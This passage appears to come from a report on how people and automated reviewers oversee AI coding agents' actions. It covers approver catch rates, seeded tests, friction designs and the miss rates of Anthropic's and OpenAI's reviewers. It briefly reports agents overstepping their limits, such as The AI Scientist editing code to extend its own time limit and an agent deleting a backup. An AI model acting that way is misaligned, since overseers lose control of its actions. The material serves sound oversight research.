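- The criterion, c, is the level at which the approver starts refusing, measured from the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means that they lean toward approving.

Both come from the catch rate and the false alarm rate:

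`d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)`

`c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]`

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(16%) is about −1. For a catch rate of 13.6% and an assumed false alarm rate of 3%, the z values are −1.10 and −1.88, which give a d′ of about 0.8 and a c of about 1.5. An approver with these values has some ability to recognize danger but is strongly inclined to approve.

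The table shows how the two error rates would change with better ability or a different inclination.

| Approver | d′ | c | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As calculated | 0.8 | 1.5 | 13.6% | 3% |
| Equally able, but no leaning either way | 0.8 | 0 | 65% | 35% |
| More able, same false alarm rate | 2.0 | 0.9 | 55% | 3% |

Telling this approver to be more suspicious could raise the catch rate to 65%, but they would then refuse a third of harmless requests. Clearer prompts or better training might raise the catch rate nearly as much without the extra refusals.

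The example combines figures from different settings. The 13.6% comes from paid testers, and the 3% is how often ordinary Claude Code users refuse real prompts, though some of those refusals were presumably justified. d′ depends heavily on the false alarm rate, taken here as 3%, and would be 1.2 at a rate of 1% and 0.2 at 10%.

The testers refused 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but 5% after 50 prompts, and the missing false alarm rate also makes this decline hard to interpret. If they refused 3% of harmless commands throughout, d′ fell from 0.9 to 0.2, and they had largely stopped telling dangerous commands from harmless ones. But if their false alarm rate fell from 3% to 0.5%, d′ stayed at 0.9 and they had only become more inclined to approve. Including harmless commands as controls would have shown which explanation was right.

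Haste and trust should also affect d′ and c differently. In the drift-diffusion example, narrowing the thresholds lowers d′ from 2.4 to 0.7 and leaves c at zero. Keeping the thresholds wide but starting closer to approval, as a trusting reviewer would, lowers d′ only to 2.2 but raises c to 0.7. A company that found a low d′ might give its approvers more time or better prompts, while a high c would suggest that the approvers' expectations are influencing their decisions.

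Accuracy scores can hide the difference between a real review and a rubber stamp. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies signal detection theory to people who work with AI advice. It argues that a system's design can change how much evidence people require before making a decision, even when their accuracy stays the same. Expertise did not prevent this change.

The formula doesn't work for someone who approves everything, because z has no finite value at 0% or 100%. Caruso and colleagues used a common correction that replaces 0 with 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials. With 20 tests and 20 controls, a person who approves all 40 gets 2.5% for both rates, so their d′ is zero.

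### Rare threats and artificial ones

Approvers may lean toward approving mainly because harmful requests are rare. Visual search researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

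The shift toward "nothing there" that Caruso and colleagues found was a change of 1.8 standard deviations in the response criterion (c), rather than a change in sensitivity (d′). Most of the experiments they combined used targets that appeared 2% to 5% of the time. Few went below 1%, where many approval gates probably operate, but larger drops in prevalence were associated with larger shifts.

When threats are rare, people searching X-ray images of baggage answer "nothing there" faster and raise fewer false alarms, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. A log of fast approvals with hardly any needless refusals could therefore reflect an approver's low expectation of danger rather than skill.

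Many countries require airports to use a form of seeded test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system projects an artificial gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was artificial, and one whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

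### Do the tests measure attention or raise it?

Tests like these were designed for training and monitoring, but they may also make people better at finding real threats. Becker and colleagues had 81 students look for a T or an O among similar letters. Each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. In one block, the researchers added 50 displays to the 150 ordinary ones, and the added displays always contained a target. Students found 74.4% of the targets on the ordinary displays in that block, compared with 68.7% in a block without additions. False alarms stayed below 2%.

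The improvement depended on what the extra displays contained. For the letter that appeared in 80% of them, the detection rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. For the other letter, it rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could easily be due to chance. In another experiment, the extra displays did not improve detection of a letter that never appeared in them. Eye tracking suggested that this pattern arose because students looked first at shapes resembling the letter that usually appeared in the extra displays.

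If approvers behave the same way, a company that tests them only on deletions will train them to look for deletions. They could score well on the tests and still approve a message that sends private data to a stranger. Varying the tests should help, though Becker and colleagues caution that covering the full range of real threats may be impractical.

The benefit may also be smaller at an approval gate. The extra displays raised the share containing a target from 20% to 40%. If 5 of a company's 1,000 requests were harmful and it added 20 tests, the share that appeared harmful would rise only from 0.5% to about 2.5%. Other findings are also less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (a study of cancer screening) found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*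 describes seven remedies tried in earlier research. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and those also raised false alarms.

Tests may make approvers more attentive, so the catch rate they produce applies to approvers who are being tested. A company that runs tests for a month, gets a good result and then stops can't assume that the result will last. Running a few tests all the time would at least measure approvers under their normal working conditions.

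### Asking approvers what will happen

A seeded test shows whether someone refused, but they may have refused for the wrong reason. *Stop Pressing 1*, Sabri's poster for the 2026 DEF CON security conference, proposes that approvers type a plain-language prediction of the agent's action before they approve it. The method compares this prediction with what the agent does and ignores the agent's own description.

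For the `sed` command, a good prediction would be "replaces every 'hello' in the file foo with 'replaced'". "Edits a file" would be true but too vague to show that the person had understood the command. Someone would have to decide how precise predictions must be, and probably use another AI model to score large numbers of them.

Sabri's seeded misbehaviors include a hidden change to a command's settings, an action that differs from the one described, and a summary that omits a side effect. These are useful because an approver who copies the agent's summary will predict the wrong thing. The method also measures how often people flag clean requests, the false alarm rate that Anthropic's experiment lacked. The poster's abstract describes the comparison but gives no results.

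A correct prediction of what an action will do shows understanding, which is only part of an approver's job. Someone could correctly predict that a command will delete old branches on the server and still forget that the user hadn't clearly asked for that. Typing a prediction also makes people think about the request, so their performance may not represent ordinary approvals. The extra thought may or may not improve their decisions.

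### What a bank would have to show

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes that a bank should have to show evidence of human approval. It sorts agents into five tiers of autonomy. In tier T2, a person approves every material action. For example, an agent that prepares loan applications pauses for approval before each change to the bank's records. In T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

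Under the proposal, a bank can't claim T2 just because its software has an approve button. The evidence would include decision times, rates of edits and refusals, whether the prompt shows the affected resource and the consequences, and the quality of a sample of reviews. The bank would also insert harmless proposals that contain a material error, and block them before they take effect. If the logs show that reviewers consistently approve by reflex, the agent counts as T3 regardless of its settings.

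This consequence is sensible because the bank would then have to justify the agent's safety without relying on the approver. But Hsu and colleagues set no thresholds for these measures, and they acknowledge that the link between the measures and the tiers needs testing in practice. They also say it is an open question whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real operations.

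### Gaming and resentment

Approvers can game most of these measures once they know about them. If a company requires 15 seconds per request, people can wait 15 seconds and approve. They can open every file without reading it, change a word in every message, or refuse a few requests at random to look attentive. Timing and edit rates therefore work better as reasons to look more closely than as targets. Seeded tests with controls are harder to game, because someone who refuses 3% of requests at random will refuse about 3% of both the harmful tests and the controls, leaving d′ near zero.

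Hidden tests can also feel like a trap. Hsu and colleagues say that such tests require labor protections and safeguards against punitive misuse. A company can also announce that it runs tests without saying when. Airport screening offers some reassurance. In research that Becker and colleagues cite, screeners said the artificial threats made their work more engaging. But screeners are hired to look for threats, and a programmer who wants to finish a task may find tests less welcome.

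Punishing individuals for poor scores would also often be unfair. An approver who catches 80% of harmful requests on average still has about a one in five chance of catching 14 or fewer out of 20. A company that disciplined everyone who scored that low would punish many good approvers for bad luck.

A low score may not be the approver's fault. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points out that poorly designed interfaces, too little time, and gaps in attention or training can all prevent people from detecting a problem. If nearly everyone fails the same test, the company should first check whether the prompt gave them enough information to catch the problem.

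## When does slowing the approver down improve the decision?

If approvers keep missing harmful requests, one possible remedy is to slow them down with friction, a deliberate delay or extra step in the approval process. The table lists the main kinds of friction and whether an approver can get past each one without reading the request.

| Friction | Example at an approval gate | Can the approver skip the reading? |
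|---|---|---|
| Waiting | The approve button stays gray for ten seconds | Yes |
| Typing a confirmation | The approver types the name of the database | Yes, if the word is always the same |
| Answering a question | The approver picks out which folder the command deletes | Only by guessing |
| Deciding first | The approver says which files the task should change, then sees the command | Yes, but they then have something to compare it with |
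| Giving a reason | The approver writes why the action is safe | Yes, with a stock phrase |
| A second approval | A colleague must also approve | Yes, if each relies on the other |

All of these take time, so if a question improves decisions, the improvement may come from the question or from the extra seconds. To tell which, we need to know how waiting alone affects decisions.

### Does waiting alone help?

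*Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested security dialogs on 2,277 people who thought they were reviewing online games. One game seemed to need a plug-in, and a fake Windows dialog asked whether to install it. The dialog listed the publisher as "Microsoft" for some people and "Miicr0s0ft" for others. A good dialog should stop more of the second group than the first.

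| Dialog | Installed the suspicious plug-in | Installed the genuine one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61% | 63% |
| Extra pop-up asking people to check the publisher | 55% | 68% |
| Moving highlight on the publisher's name | 43% | 70% |
| The same highlight, plus a wait of about five seconds | 31% | 60% |
| Retyping the publisher's name | 32% | 60% |

With the ordinary dialog, the publisher's name made almost no difference to what people did. The highlight made a large difference, raising d′ from about 0.1 to 0.7, where d′ is a signal detection measure of how well people told the two plug-ins apart. Adding a wait to the highlight cut installations of both plug-ins by 10 to 12 percentage points but left d′ at 0.7. The wait seems to have made people more willing to refuse without making them better at telling the plug-ins apart.

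The wait may still have made some people look at the publisher's name. Afterward, 53% of those who saw the suspicious name and had to wait could identify the publisher, compared with 43% of those who saw only the highlight. With about 95 people in each group, chance could explain that difference.

A second experiment compared waits of five and ten seconds in a dialog asking for permission to read files. The longer wait lowered approval of a dangerous request from 27% to 19%, but also lowered approval of a harmless one from 36% to 24%. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues concluded that the extra five seconds had no apparent value.

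A pause may work better when the approver's trust in the AI is high. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), people worked through 30 problems in a row. For each one, they answered alone, saw an AI's prediction, gave a final answer, learned which answers were right and rated their trust in the AI. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. Forcing people to pause for ten seconds when their trust was high made them accept wrong advice less often. When trust was low, a ten-second delay presented as the AI "thinking" did not make people more likely to accept good advice.

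This would be hard to copy in an approval gate. The participants reported their trust after every problem, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not infer it accurately from behavior alone. The participants had also worked out their own answer before the pause, so they had something to think about during it. An approver who is waiting for a button to become active and doesn't understand the command has much less to think about.

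### Thinking about reasons

In the meta-analysis of moral dilemmas mentioned earlier, time limits and forced delays had no reliable effect on average. But what people think about can matter. Thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms in a study also mentioned earlier (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, 2023).

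In three experiments, with 165, 249 and 503 people, each person judged 48 dilemmas. One group thought about reasons for their answers and another relied on intuition. Kara-Yakoubian reported in January 2025 that the effect of thinking about reasons appeared in all three experiments. The group that thought about reasons sometimes took slightly longer, but the extra time did not consistently account for the effect.

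In the third experiment, a group who thought about their intuitions before answering showed no similar increase, which suggests that reflection has to be about reasons to have this effect. Effects on the other two quantities in the CNI model were inconsistent. Thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to consequences only in the second experiment, and it made them favor action in the first and inaction in the second.

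Greater sensitivity to norms doesn't necessarily make a decision better, and the researchers didn't control which reasons people thought about. An approver who has to give a reason might recall that the user allowed the agent to send only summary totals, but could equally write that the task is urgent. The dilemmas also included all the information participants needed, whereas an approver can't work out what `python3 setup.py` does by reasoning if the prompt doesn't show the script.

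### Forcing people to think before they follow an AI

The best-known experiment on friction and AI advice, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), tested cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that interrupt a quick, habitual decision and push people to reason. The idea comes partly from medicine, where a doctor may have to complete a checklist or rule out an alternative diagnosis.

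The researchers showed 199 people pictures of meals. The task was to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with one that tasted similar but contained less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with a note when the AI was uncertain. Others got one of three forcing designs:

- They had to click a button to see the suggestion.
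- They had to answer first and could then change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds, with the picture in front of them, before the suggestion appeared.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

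The forcing designs cut over-reliance by a quarter, but people who used them still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these figures imply that accuracy on the other three quarters fell from roughly 72% to 67%. Forcing people to think may therefore have also led them to reject some good advice.

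When harmful proposals are rare, friction causes more needless refusals for each harmful action it stops. If it changed an approver's decisions by the same amounts in the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, 5 of them harmful, it would stop about one more harmful action and cause about 50 more needless refusals. This could be worthwhile for actions that might destroy a company's data, but not for every edit to a file.

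The 30-second wait did not differ significantly from the other two designs. This may not contradict the evidence against waiting alone, because participants waited before they saw the suggestion and could use the time to form their own view. Most approval gates show the proposed action first, so a delay on the approve button comes after the approver has seen the agent's answer, when it may be too late to avoid anchoring.

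People mildly disliked the forcing designs. They rated them as more complex, 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. Their trust and their wish to use the system again were slightly lower, but not significantly so. People who liked and trusted a design more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its approval prompt by user satisfaction could end up with the least protective one.

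Buçinca and colleagues also compared people by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing designs helped both groups choose the right ingredient. But only people with a high need for cognition became significantly better at the whole task, including the replacement, rising from 2% to 11%, while the rest went from 3% to 6%. Forcing designs may therefore be least helpful to the people most inclined to approve without checking.

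### Later tests are less encouraging

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, studied a task closer to an approver's work. They had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted mistake, such as a missing step. Before giving a final judgment, some people identified an assumption behind a step, some considered what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, and some did both. A control group only clicked "Proceed".

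People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest planted mistakes, and people who answered the what-if question missed the most. Those two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group after correction for multiple comparisons. Doing both didn't help either. The abstract's claim that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance" is generous, since people who answered it didn't clearly do better than the control group.

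An analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks found lower odds of accurate feedback with the assumptions question than with the button. It also reversed the raw finding that people did worse on tasks with mistakes, so a coding error may explain these results. Either way, the evidence for the question is weak, plausibly because the questions had no right or wrong answers and people could get past them without noticing what was wrong with the plan. Participants considered the what-if question more helpful, although it had the worst results.

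Other research also suggests that extra effort isn't enough:

- *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition.
- *Who Does What?* (2026) points to findings that forcing steps can make automation bias worse.
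- In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), people spent nearly twice as long on a language model's advice about numerical estimates when they had to work out the answer from it. The experiment found that more time with the advice did not necessarily lead to better use of it.

Deciding first can also lose its benefit if the AI then argues for its own choice. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), some people gave an answer and then read an explanation arguing that the AI's choice was better than theirs. They followed wrong suggestions about as often as people given ordinary one-sided explanations. An agent that fluently defends its command after a refusal could have the same effect on an approver.

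### Adding a second approver

A second approval is the most demanding kind of friction because it takes another person's time. It helps most when the two people make different mistakes. If two people each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch about 25%, so two inattentive approvers are still a weak defense. If each also refused 3% of harmless commands, together they would refuse about 6%.

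In practice, two approvers probably share many blind spots because they see the same prompt, and each may check less carefully because the other is also checking. The closest available research is on second opinions, which differ from second approvals because the first person can ignore them. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), the effect of a second opinion on people using AI advice did not depend significantly on where they thought the second opinion came from. This is a reason to choose a second approver for what they know or can see, such as the contents of a script that the first approver didn't open.

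### What browser warnings show about habit

The experiments on forcing people to think lasted minutes or an hour, but an approver may face the same step every day for months. Browser warnings are a better guide to how people respond to that repetition, because millions of people see them in ordinary life.

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox, mostly in May and June 2013. The table shows how often users went on to the site despite a warning. A certificate warning means the browser couldn't confirm the site's identity.

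| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7% | 23% |
| Phishing (a site that tricks people into giving up information) | 9% | 18% |
| Certificate | 33% | 70% |

Most users heeded most kinds of warning, and the kinds they ignored most were also the least reliable. Nearly every warning about malicious software or phishing was correct, whereas harmless sites that are badly configured often trigger certificate warnings. Approval prompts are also often false alarms, probably even more often than certificate warnings.

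Of the Chrome users who ignored a certificate warning, 47% decided within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who turned back decided within 3.5 seconds. Users also ignored the most common certificate error faster and more often than the others, which Akhawe and Felt interpret as warning fatigue. But Chrome didn't remember earlier decisions, so some people may have been quickly dismissing a warning about a site they already knew to be safe.

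Extra clicks did little to deter people from bypassing browser warnings. Chrome required two clicks to get past a warning about malicious software or phishing, and Firefox required one, yet Chrome users went ahead more often. Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks, and about 85% of the people who reached the last one completed it. The browsers also differed in other ways, which limits the comparison. Still, the results fit Akhawe and Felt's suggestion that people decide once, at the start, and that later clicks only carry out the decision. Asking "Are you sure?" after an approver clicks the approve button would therefore probably do little to change the decision.

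The placement of the important fact in a warning seems to matter more than slowing the user down. Chrome named the type of certificate error in its main text, and the share of users who went ahead ranged from 57% to 82% depending on the type. Firefox left this information to its final dialog, and the type of error made little difference to whether users went ahead. Users also rarely look for missing details, and Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of certificate warnings.

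### Can a prompt survive repetition?

Changing a warning's appearance can make people notice it again. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues describe earlier work by Kim and Wogalter in which a new design restored people's alertness, but habituation returned when the familiar design did. Varying the design may therefore increase attention for a while, but it doesn't show the approver which part of a command is dangerous.

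In their third experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tried to habituate people to a dialog and then test which designs still worked. They asked 872 people to answer as many copies of the dialog as they could in five minutes. For about the first half, only "Yes" worked, and one line of text contained nothing useful. The researchers then replaced that line with a notice that pressing "No" would end the task early.

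When people could click "Yes" immediately, at most 20% noticed the key fact the first time, even when the line containing it was in yellow on black. Of those who had to retype the line, 74% noticed, compared with 58% of those who swiped the mouse across it and 59% of those who saw a moving highlight and had a short wait. The wait probably helped by stopping people from clicking before they could look. But nobody tested a wait without a highlight, so this is evidence for delay combined with a pointer to the key fact, not for delay alone.

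The swipe also delayed people less with practice, as its median time fell from 37 seconds to under five. Part of that drop is welcome, since people had learned how the gesture worked. But most people practiced on only about 22 dialogs, and they may have looked for a way to avoid the task because it was annoying. An approver who has already handled two hundred harmless requests could learn to swipe without reading.

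Delaying an approval request may also help when it would otherwise interrupt the user. Security Magazine's *People Disregard Security Warnings Because of Bad Timing* describes a study by Brigham Young University and Chrome engineers in which up to 90% of users disregarded warnings that interrupted them, for example while they were typing or watching a video. An agent's request could wait for a natural break in the user's work, but the agent may then sit idle.

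### How friction backfires

*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an analysis of more than 100 studies which found that people generally prefer to avoid mental effort. An approver who dislikes a slower prompt can often switch it off, as many users of coding agents already do. If a slower prompt raises the catch rate from 40% to 60% among people who keep it, but four in ten turn it off and then catch nothing, the overall rate falls from 40% to 36%.

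People also find shortcuts through required steps. Someone who must write a reason for every approval can paste "needed for the task" each time, and someone who must type "approve" learns to do it as automatically as they once clicked. The company then has a log full of reasons and confirmations that looks like careful review.

Delay can cause harm when the proposed action would prevent a greater harm. Suppose an agent finds that a server is leaking 100 customer records a second and asks to shut it down. A 30-second wait would expose 3,000 more records. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues slowed only the risky choice and always let people cancel at once. That is sensible for installing software, but in an emergency, refusing may be the risky choice. An approver needs a quick way to approve protective actions, preferably ones that are easy to reverse, with a fuller review afterward.

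### When to use it

A delay is easier to justify when it applies to few requests. A ten-second wait on each of 200 requests a day adds 33 minutes and soon becomes routine. Limiting the wait to the five riskiest requests reduces the total to less than a minute. Salerno and colleagues suggest showing in the prompt whether the user could undo an action, and reserving stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for actions that are hard to undo.

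The extra step should address the particular risk of the action, and the correct answer should depend on the request. If an agent asks to delete old branches from a server, the prompt could list them and ask whether the deletion will remove the copies on the user's machine, the copies on the server, or both. A user who meant to delete only their own copies could then notice the mistake. Retyping the name of a production database works similarly, provided the name isn't the same in every request.

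For a delay to help, checking must also be easier than redoing the task. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with a total of 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Approvers who are asked a question about a script that would take them ten minutes to read will mostly guess.

A company should test any new step before relying on it. It could randomly assign approvers to an ordinary prompt, a prompt with a question, or a prompt with a wait as long as the question usually takes. Comparing the last two groups would show whether the question does more than add a delay. Hossain and colleagues similarly gave two groups identical facts in different arrangements, so that only the arrangement could explain a difference between them.

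The company could then use seeded tests and harmless controls to tell whether the question improves judgment or just makes people refuse more. About 93 seeded tests per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 70%, though more would be needed if the same few people answered many of them. The trial should run for weeks, because a new step may work only while it is new. The company should also analyze everyone in the group they were assigned to, even if they switch the question off.

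## Which actions should wait for a person at all?

Friction works best on a few requests, so someone first has to choose which ones. A company can sort actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone could undo it. It can also have the user approve a plan once instead of each step, let reversible actions run and review them later, or forbid some actions outright. Most products combine several of these methods.

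### Sorting by harm and reversibility

| | Easy to undo | Hard or impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Little harm if wrong** | Editing a draft: let it run | Emailing a colleague a routine report: let it run within limits |
| **Serious harm if wrong** | Changing prices in an online shop: save the old prices and check soon, or ask first | Deleting a customer database: ask first or forbid |

An action may need approval even if it can be reversed. If an agent sets the wrong prices, restoring the old ones takes seconds, but hundreds of customers may already have bought at the wrong ones. An undo button helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Routine emails can't be unsent, but approving every one would take up too much of a user's day. Limiting the agent to known recipients is more practical.

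Whether an action is reversible can depend on facts that the command doesn't show. For example, `git reset --hard` returns a project's files to their last saved version, which can destroy hours of work unless everything has been saved. Anthropic now gives auto mode's reviewer the project's current status before such a command runs. A backup makes a deletion reversible only if the agent can't delete the backup too, as an agent did at PocketOS.

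Small actions can add up. Fifty refunds of $20 cost as much as one of $1,000, so a limit on each refund also needs a limit on the daily total. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, copying the raw rows into a file was an ordinary edit, and the harm would have come from sending the file. Approval gates are therefore most useful where data or money leaves the company's control.

A meeting of AI researchers and companies in Singapore in May 2026 led to a survey of tiered approvals already in use. OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, asked users to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required them to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a simple confirmation or hand control back so the user can change the details. The Singapore government's framework for agents lists four triggers for approval: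 high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behavior and limits set by the user.

The survey also favors relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. That makes sense for common mistakes, but a good record is weak evidence about rare ones.

### Plans, later reviews and bans

Approving a plan replaces dozens of decisions with one, and users seem to read plans, since they reject 39% of them. But an agent may not stick to its plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

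In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh explain why this is risky. An agent turns a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can go wrong at either step or change its approach when it meets an error. One of their examples is The AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who had approved a plan to "run the experiments" would not have agreed to that edit.

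Plan approval is safer when the plan also serves as a list of permissions. For "clean up old branches", the plan would list each branch and whether the agent may delete its copy on the server. The harness would then stop the agent before any deletion not on the list. This takes the user more work than approving a general description, but they only do it once.

Reviewing actions afterward removes the wait. Auto mode lets an agent edit most files inside the project without a check, because users can inspect and reverse those edits through version control. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends batch review, in which the agent finishes a unit of work and presents all the changes together, so that the reviewer can see how they fit together. But a tired developer can skim sixty edits at the end of the day as easily as sixty prompts during it, and by then the agent may have spent hours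 building on a mistake.

A ban takes no attention once in place. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro use their settings to block the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and everything in it. Bans suit actions that an agent almost never needs. If the agent needs them often, users will look for a way around the ban, like the Cursor user who switched off delete protection. Withholding the password to the live database is more reliable than forbidding certain commands, because an agent may find another command that does the same thing.

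### A day of 200 actions

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a day for a developer at an online shop. The numbers in the table are invented, except the share of actions that stay inside a sandbox. That share, 93%, comes from a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

| What the agent tries to do | Actions | Check |
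|---|---|---|
| Read files, search and run tests in the sandbox | 126 | None |
| Edit project files under version control | 60 | The developer reviews them in two batches |
| Download approved packages, save work to its own branch on the server | 8 | An automated reviewer |
| Email 3,000 customers, change the live database, issue a large refund, release the new version | 4 | The developer approves each one first |
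| Delete a folder outside the project, upload customer records to a public site | 2 | A fixed rule blocks both |

Reviewing all 200 actions for 54 seconds each, the best time in the earlier example, would take the developer three hours. Two 15-minute batch reviews and four five-minute approvals would take 50 minutes, and each of the four riskiest requests would get more than five times as much review time.

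The savings come at the price of sorting errors, since a harmful action in the first row meets no check at all. A rough comparison ignores the batch reviews, the automated reviewer and the bans. Sorting then stops more harm than reviewing everything if

`share of harmful actions sent to the person × catch rate on those > catch rate when reviewing everything`

If the developer would catch 80% of harmful actions among four requests but 40% among 200, sorting catches more than reviewing everything as long as it sends the developer more than half of the harmful actions. If the catch rate among 200 requests were 14%, about what Anthropic's testers achieved, sending 18% would be enough. These shares should weight each harmful action by the damage it does, because one missed database deletion could outweigh many correctly sorted edits.

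### When nobody answers

If the developer goes home before the agent asks to email the 3,000 customers, the request should expire and count as refused, because a late email usually does less damage than a wrong one. If silence counted as approval, the busiest approvers would let the most actions through, and risky actions would go ahead when nobody was watching.

The agent should also have to ask again after a request lapses, because the customer list may have changed by morning. The harness should report to the agent that nobody approved the action, so that it doesn't treat the silence as a technical fault and try another route. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code runs with no way to ask a user, repeated blocks in auto mode end the process.

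Refusing an action by default is safe only when doing nothing is safe. An agent that stops halfway through moving records between two databases may leave some customers' records in neither. An agent that waits until morning for permission to renew a website's security certificate may let the site go offline overnight.

Some of these problems are avoidable. The agent can ask before it starts moving records instead of halfway through, and a request that becomes urgent can go to a second person. For emergencies, the company can approve in advance a limited protective step that deletes nothing, such as disconnecting a server that is leaking data. The exception should be narrow, because an agent that wrongly thinks there is an emergency can use it too.

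### What automated reviewers see and block

An automated reviewer can check actions that are too risky to run unchecked but too numerous for a person to review. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer one. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code start in auto mode on every plan, beginning with version 2.1.283.

| | Anthropic's auto mode | OpenAI's Auto-review |
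|---|---|---|
| Runs without its review | Reading files, editing files in the project, actions the user's narrower rules allow | Actions inside the sandbox |
| What it considers | The user's messages and the agent's actions | The user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect |
| What it aims to block | Destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, bypassing review | Leaking or deleting data, weakening security, running untrusted code, obeying outside instructions that conflict with the user's |
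| When it stops for a person | After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session | When the agent finds no safer way to continue |

Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its reviewer so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into approving something. It also hides the files and web pages the agent has read, because they could contain hostile instructions. As a result, the reviewer can't always trace where a detail came from. If an agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

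Auto mode's reviewer works in two stages. A quick first check leans toward blocking, and only the actions it flags get a second check with step-by-step reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, the first check alone would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions that were harmless. Adding the second check cut this to 0.4% but also let more harmful actions through. Auto mode never approves some actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

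Auto-review uses a simpler boundary, the edge of the sandbox. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 would have left the sandbox and interrupted the user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of these and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 actions a day would stop to ask its user about once every 17 working days.

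Another approach is to predict what a particular user would decide. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which data an assistant could share in various situations and trained a model to predict their answers. The model was right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% of the time when it was confident. But participants often gave too much or too little permission, so a model that predicted their answers perfectly would repeat their mistakes. The study covered only data sharing, where preferences matter more than they do for a command that might delete a database.

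### How often automated reviewers are wrong

The share of harmful actions that these reviewers miss varies enormously from test to test.

| Harmful actions tested | Reviewer | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real cases of an agent going too far | Auto mode | 17% |
| Artificial attacks, after Anthropic had strengthened the reviewer | Auto mode | 7% |
| Artificial cases of an agent going too far | Auto-review | 10% |
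| Actions following ambiguous requests | Auto mode | 81% |

The first three figures come from the companies that make the reviewers, though an outside firm, Apollo Research, supplied the attacks for the second. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic says that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

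In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests deliberately written so that the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the extent of the change or the risk was not. Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorized.

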